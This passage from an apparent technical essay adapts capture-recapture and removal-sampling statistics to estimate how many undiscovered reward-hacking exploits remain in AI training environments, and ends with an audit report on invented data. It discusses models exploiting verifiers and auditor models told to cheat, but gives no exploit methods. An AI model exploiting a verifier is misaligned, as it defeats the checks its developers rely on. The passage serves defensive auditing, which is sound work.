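The standard error in the example is 13.4, whereas Chapman's would be 7.0 with two lists of 30 finds each, 15 of them shared. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the second count. It would be 90 if the second round found 20 exploits and 180 if it found 25. If the second round found 30 or more, there would be no estimate.

Lockwood and Schneider consider the method quite unreliable when each pass catches less than 20 per cent of the fish. Estimates can be poor even when the share is somewhat higher. In Geer's example, someone removes 78 frogs from a pond and then 57 more. The formula gives an estimate of 290 frogs, with a standard error of about 117.

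The rounds must also be equally thorough, and they may not be when the auditors differ. In the earlier example, the humans found 24 exploits, the model found 30, and they shared 12. If the humans had gone first and the developer had repaired the exploits they found, the model would have found 18, and the removal estimate would be 96. If the model had gone first, the humans would have found 12, and the estimate would be 50. The overlap estimate is 60 in either order.

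Removal doesn't solve the problem of unequal catchability either. In the environment with 20 easy and 80 hard exploits, the first round finds 26 on average and the second finds nine. The removal estimate is 40, the same as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate and well below the true total of 100. Catchability can also fall between rounds. Lockwood and Schneider cite a study of salmon and trout in two Norwegian streams, where removal may have underestimated the number of fish by up to 50 per cent because they avoided the electric current on the second pass. Exploits could likewise become harder to catch if an auditor avoids parts of the verifier that look recently patched.

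A third round helps show that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. *Who needs closure?*, a study of removal sampling when animals can enter the area, found that catches of Chinook salmon fell steeply and then settled at a low, steady level, which was evidence that new fish were arriving. Finds that level off in an exploit audit could likewise mean that repairs are creating new exploits. But five rounds in the environment with 20 easy and 80 hard exploits would find about 26, 9, 7, 6 and 5, even though no new exploits appear. To distinguish these cases, a developer can try each late find on a copy of the original environment. If it works there, the repairs didn't create it.

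Some automated loops repair the environment after every successful attack, so each round finds exactly one exploit and the count per round never falls. The number of attempts needed to find each exploit is then more useful. The developer can plot exploits found per 100 attempts against the number already found, and extend the line to where it reaches zero. This old fisheries method needs an accurate record of effort. Geer suggests treating a program's public patches as a removal process, where a steady stream of patches would suggest that flaws are dense. He notes that one patch may fix several flaws. The stream could also stay steady because more people have started looking.

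Software testers can repair faults without losing the overlap by leaving a counter in place of each fault they fix. The counter records every later occasion when the fault would have caused a failure. Hayakawa and Yip (2000), in *A Gibbs-Sampler Approach to Estimate the Number of Faults in a System*, compared this design with plain removal on 43 faults from a system that registers aircraft movements. The counters gave more precise estimates, while removal tended to give lower ones. However, the researchers simulated the later encounters assuming that every fault was equally easy to trigger, so the comparison doesn't show how counters perform on faults of mixed difficulty.

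Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999) found in *Estimating the Number of Faults* that plain removal becomes the better choice once testing has found about two-thirds of the faults. Their calculation assumes that a repeat find takes as much effort as a new one. When a model makes the repeat find, the developer may have little to do beyond matching it, so recording repeats is probably worthwhile for longer.

An unpatched copy is simpler than a counter and keeps both methods available. Lockwood and Schneider recommend marking and releasing fish for the same reason: a biologist can ignore the marked fish to get a removal estimate or count them to get an overlap estimate. In one of their examples, the same catches give a removal estimate of 333 fish and an overlap estimate of 744, because the second pass was less effective than the first.

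### A random check across environments

A developer wouldn't have to argue that two auditors were independent if one auditor's list were a random sample of all the exploits. She can't draw that sample, because nobody has a complete list of exploits, but she does have a list of her environments. She can audit all of them lightly, then search a random subset intensively.

Epidemiologists call the random part of this design an *anchor stream*. Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, illustrate it with a retirement community that offers voluntary tests for an infection. People who think they are at risk are more likely to come forward, so the results are a poor guide to how many residents are infected. After voluntary testing closes, staff test a random sample of residents. Whether someone is in that sample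 has nothing to do with whether they came forward, so the two sources are independent by design. The estimate is:

total cases = cases from voluntary testing + (cases found only in the random sample / share of residents sampled)

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, applied a refined version to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 whose cancer had returned. Researchers then reviewed the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random and found 31 recurrences, of which 19 were new. The 200 patients are 19.4 per cent of the total, so those 19 represent about 98 recurrences that the hospital reports had missed. These are the three estimates from the same data:

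| Method | Estimated recurrences | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 160 | 113 to 206 |
| Chapman's formula | 159 | 120 to 263 |
| Anchor-stream estimate | 162 | 130 to 204 |

Chapman's formula does worse because it uses only 12 shared cases to estimate how thorough the random sample was. The anchor-stream estimate uses the sampling rate, which the researchers knew because they had set it.

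A developer with 500 environments could do the same. Suppose a cheap audit of all 500 shows that 60 are exploitable. She then picks 100 of the 500 at random, searches them intensively, and finds ten exploitable environments that the cheap audit missed. Since she sampled a fifth of the collection, the cheap audit probably missed about 50 in all, which brings the estimated total to 110. The variance formula from Lyles and colleagues gives a standard error of about 14. Sampling half of the environments would reduce it to about 7.

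The estimate here counts exploitable environments, but the same reasoning works for counting separate exploits. If the intensive search finds 25 exploits that the less intensive audit missed in the 100 sampled environments, there are probably about 125 such exploits across all 500. The margin of error will be wide if a few environments contain most of them.

Lyles and colleagues set four conditions, which translate easily to environments:

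- Draw the random sample after the cheap audit ends, so that nobody searches the sampled environments harder than the rest.
- Record the results of both searches for each environment.
- Search every environment in the sample, including those that are slow or awkward to run.
- Make sure the intensive search reaches the right verdict on each one.

A developer can use several cheap auditors, since Doerfler and colleagues show that an analyst can pool any number of non-random sources into one list. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) notes that the sample can also be stratified, so a developer could sample more heavily among environments with unusual verifiers. If many tasks share a verifier, they are better treated as one unit, because a single flaw may affect them all.

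### When the intensive search also misses exploits

The requirement for a correct verdict is the weak point. A laboratory test can detect nearly every infection, but no known search finds every exploit. Random selection makes the sampled environments representative of the others, but the intensive auditors may still overlook the same hidden exploits as the less intensive ones.

In *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023) correct for imperfect tests using their sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test detects. If there are no false positives, the correction divides the detected rate by the sensitivity. In the example, the less intensive audit seems to have missed 50 exploitable environments. If the intensive search detects 80 per cent of the environments that audit missed, the corrected figure is about 63,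 and if it detects half, it is 100.

Nobody publishes sensitivity figures for exploit searches, as test manufacturers do for their tests. A developer could get a rough figure from the sample itself, provided the intensive auditors don't know which environments the cheap audit flagged. If the cheap audit had flagged 12 of the 100, and the intensive search independently broke nine of those, that would suggest a sensitivity of 75 per cent. But those 12 were easy enough for a cheap audit to break, so the intensive search probably does worse on exploitable environments the cheap audit missed. Without a sensitivity figure she can defend, the developer should report 110 as a minimum, subject to chance.

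The cancer study also had conflicting verdicts. A check of the hospital reports had confirmed 15 recurrences in the random sample, but the second review of the records rejected three of them, and Doerfler and colleagues counted those three as non-recurrences. Conflicts over exploits are easier to resolve, because if an exploit works on a clean copy, the environment is exploitable and any search that missed it was wrong.

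### One more auditor or a random audit

A developer with budget left could hire another auditor or check a random sample. Chang and Zhang compare these options in an example where three AI reviewers select papers for human experts.

Their limit on how many papers one more reviewer can add is the number of accepted papers that exactly one reviewer selected, divided by the number of reviewers. Each of the three reviewers selected 30 accepted papers that the other two did not, so the limit is 90 / 3 = 30. The reasoning assumes that reviewers are interchangeable, so a fourth who replaced the third should select about 30 accepted papers that the first two did not. The third may already have selected some of those, so the fourth adds at most 30 to the original list, ignoring chance.

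This is far below the number of papers still missing, which is at least 150 if the reviewers are positively dependent. So a fourth auditor finding few new exploits doesn't show that few remain. The limit also doesn't apply to a new kind of auditor, such as a source-aware model or a human team that searches an environment after three blind models have.

The random audit checks papers that no reviewer selected. Chang and Zhang want to estimate how many of these 800 papers are acceptable, to within 50 and with 95 per cent confidence. A bound that holds for any population requires 473 checks, but an exact calculation for 800 papers reduces this to 192. Neither number depends on how many reviewers there were. If positive dependence holds, the 192 checks should turn up at least 36 acceptable papers on average. If they turn up so few that the total missed is clearly below 150, the reviewers can't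 have been positively dependent, so the audit also tests the assumption behind the overlap bound.

In this example, 192 checks would take nearly the whole budget of 200 further expert reviews, while a fourth reviewer would need reviews only for the papers she newly selects. But the audit is the only option that measures what everyone missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, without assumptions about how the search works, checking the items it selected cannot put an upper bound on the number it missed, no matter how many are checked.

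They also show that the number of checks needed to rule out m missed items in a pool of N0 is roughly proportional to N0/m. In the example with 500 environments, the cheap audit found no exploits in 440. If the developer checked a random 113 of these and also found none, she could rule out ten or more exploitable environments with 95 per cent confidence. She would have to check 418 to rule out even one.

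These calculations assume that each check gives a definitive answer. That holds in the paper example, where "acceptable" means that the expert accepts the paper. But an environment may still be exploitable after a search fails to find an exploit, so the 113 clean results would rule out only environments with exploits that the intensive search could have found.

### How many remain and how likely a run is to find one

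The number of remaining exploits is different from the chance that a training run will encounter one. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out that ten defects in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

Suppose one environment has 100 undiscovered exploits, and the model uses each once in 10 million attempts. Another has a single undiscovered exploit, which the model uses once in 1,000 attempts. If training didn't change these rates, a run of 256,000 attempts would include about three uses of an exploit in the first environment and 256 in the second. The environment with one exploit is much more dangerous for that run.

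Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas estimate the chance of meeting an unseen defect as s/n, where s is the number of defects reported exactly once and n is the total number of reports. A developer can apply this estimate to attempts sampled from the model before training. If she samples 10,000 attempts and four exploits appear exactly once, the chance that the next attempt uses an unseen exploit is about 4 in 10,000. At 256 attempts per training step, that is about one such attempt every ten steps.

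She has to count every occurrence of each exploit, because a list with one entry per exploit would make every exploit look rare. The attempts must also come from the model she plans to train, working on the tasks it will train on. Attempts from an exploit-seeking model would instead show how likely that model is to find a new exploit.

On average, s/n slightly overestimates the true chance, which is the safer error, but a single estimate can easily be too low. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, s/n was at or above the true chance only 53 per cent of the time. The upper limit from Li and colleagues holds at a chosen confidence level, even if the developer checks it after every session and stops when she likes the result.

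Both methods describe a fixed model, but training changes the model, so the number of remaining exploits still matters. It is best to report both figures and say which model the chance applies to.

### A model report

The following report uses invented data. It covers one coding environment, which the developer froze after moving the verifier into a separate container.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
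| Unit | A flaw, counted by the smallest repair that removes its cause |
| Auditors | Two human teams, and two models from different companies |
| Access | All four could read the verifier's code. None had internet access or a list of known exploits |
| Effort | 80 hours for each team and 5,000 attempts for each model |
| Confirmation | Up to five reruns of each find on a clean copy |
| Matching | A judge who didn't know which auditor had reported each find |

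The auditors found 50 different exploits. Every capture history appears in this table:

| | Both models | Only model A | Only model B | Neither model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both teams** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Only team 1** | 5 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| **Only team 2** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Neither team** | 4 | 6 | 5 | ? |

Before the audits, the developer decided to combine the two teams' findings into one list and the two models' findings into another, because she expected a team and a model to be less alike than two models. The data support that choice, since the Lincoln–Petersen estimate from the two models alone is 42, which is less than the number of exploits already found.

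The teams found 35 exploits, the models found 35 and the two lists share 20. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 61, so about 11 exploits remain, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 28. Every auditor searched the whole environment with the same access, so positive dependence is more likely than negative. The developer therefore reports 11 as an estimated minimum. The sensitivity table multiplies the number missed and its interval by the odds ratio between the two lists:

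| Odds ratio | Missed by everyone | 95 per cent interval | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 to 14 | 55 |
| 1 | 11 | 4 to 28 | 61 |
| 2 | 21 | 8 to 55 | 71 |
| 3 | 32 | 12 to 83 | 82 |
| 5 | 54 | 21 to 138 | 104 |

In two cases, a team's find and a model's find were too similar to tell apart with confidence. The report counts these two pairs as four different exploits. If each pair is a single exploit, the minimum falls from 11 to about seven.

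The developer also ran both models on the same frozen copy without letting them read the verifier's code. The models found 14 of the 50 exploits and no new ones. These results aren't part of the estimate, but they show which exploits a model can find without seeing the code.

The report should also list the claims that it doesn't support:

- *At most 138 exploits remain.* That figure depends on an odds ratio of 5, which is an assumption, and exploits that no auditor could ever find would add to it.
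- *The environment will be safe once the developer repairs all 50.* Others probably remain, and the repairs may create new ones, so the repaired version needs its own audits.
- *A fifth auditor would find at most six more.* Dividing the 24 exploits with one finder by the four auditors gives six, but human teams and models aren't interchangeable.
- *A training run has a low chance of finding an exploit.* The auditors had instructions to cheat and could read the code, so their results don't show how often the model in training would produce any of these exploits.
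- *Other environments have about as many exploits.* The developer chose this one herself, and only a random sample could support a claim about the rest.
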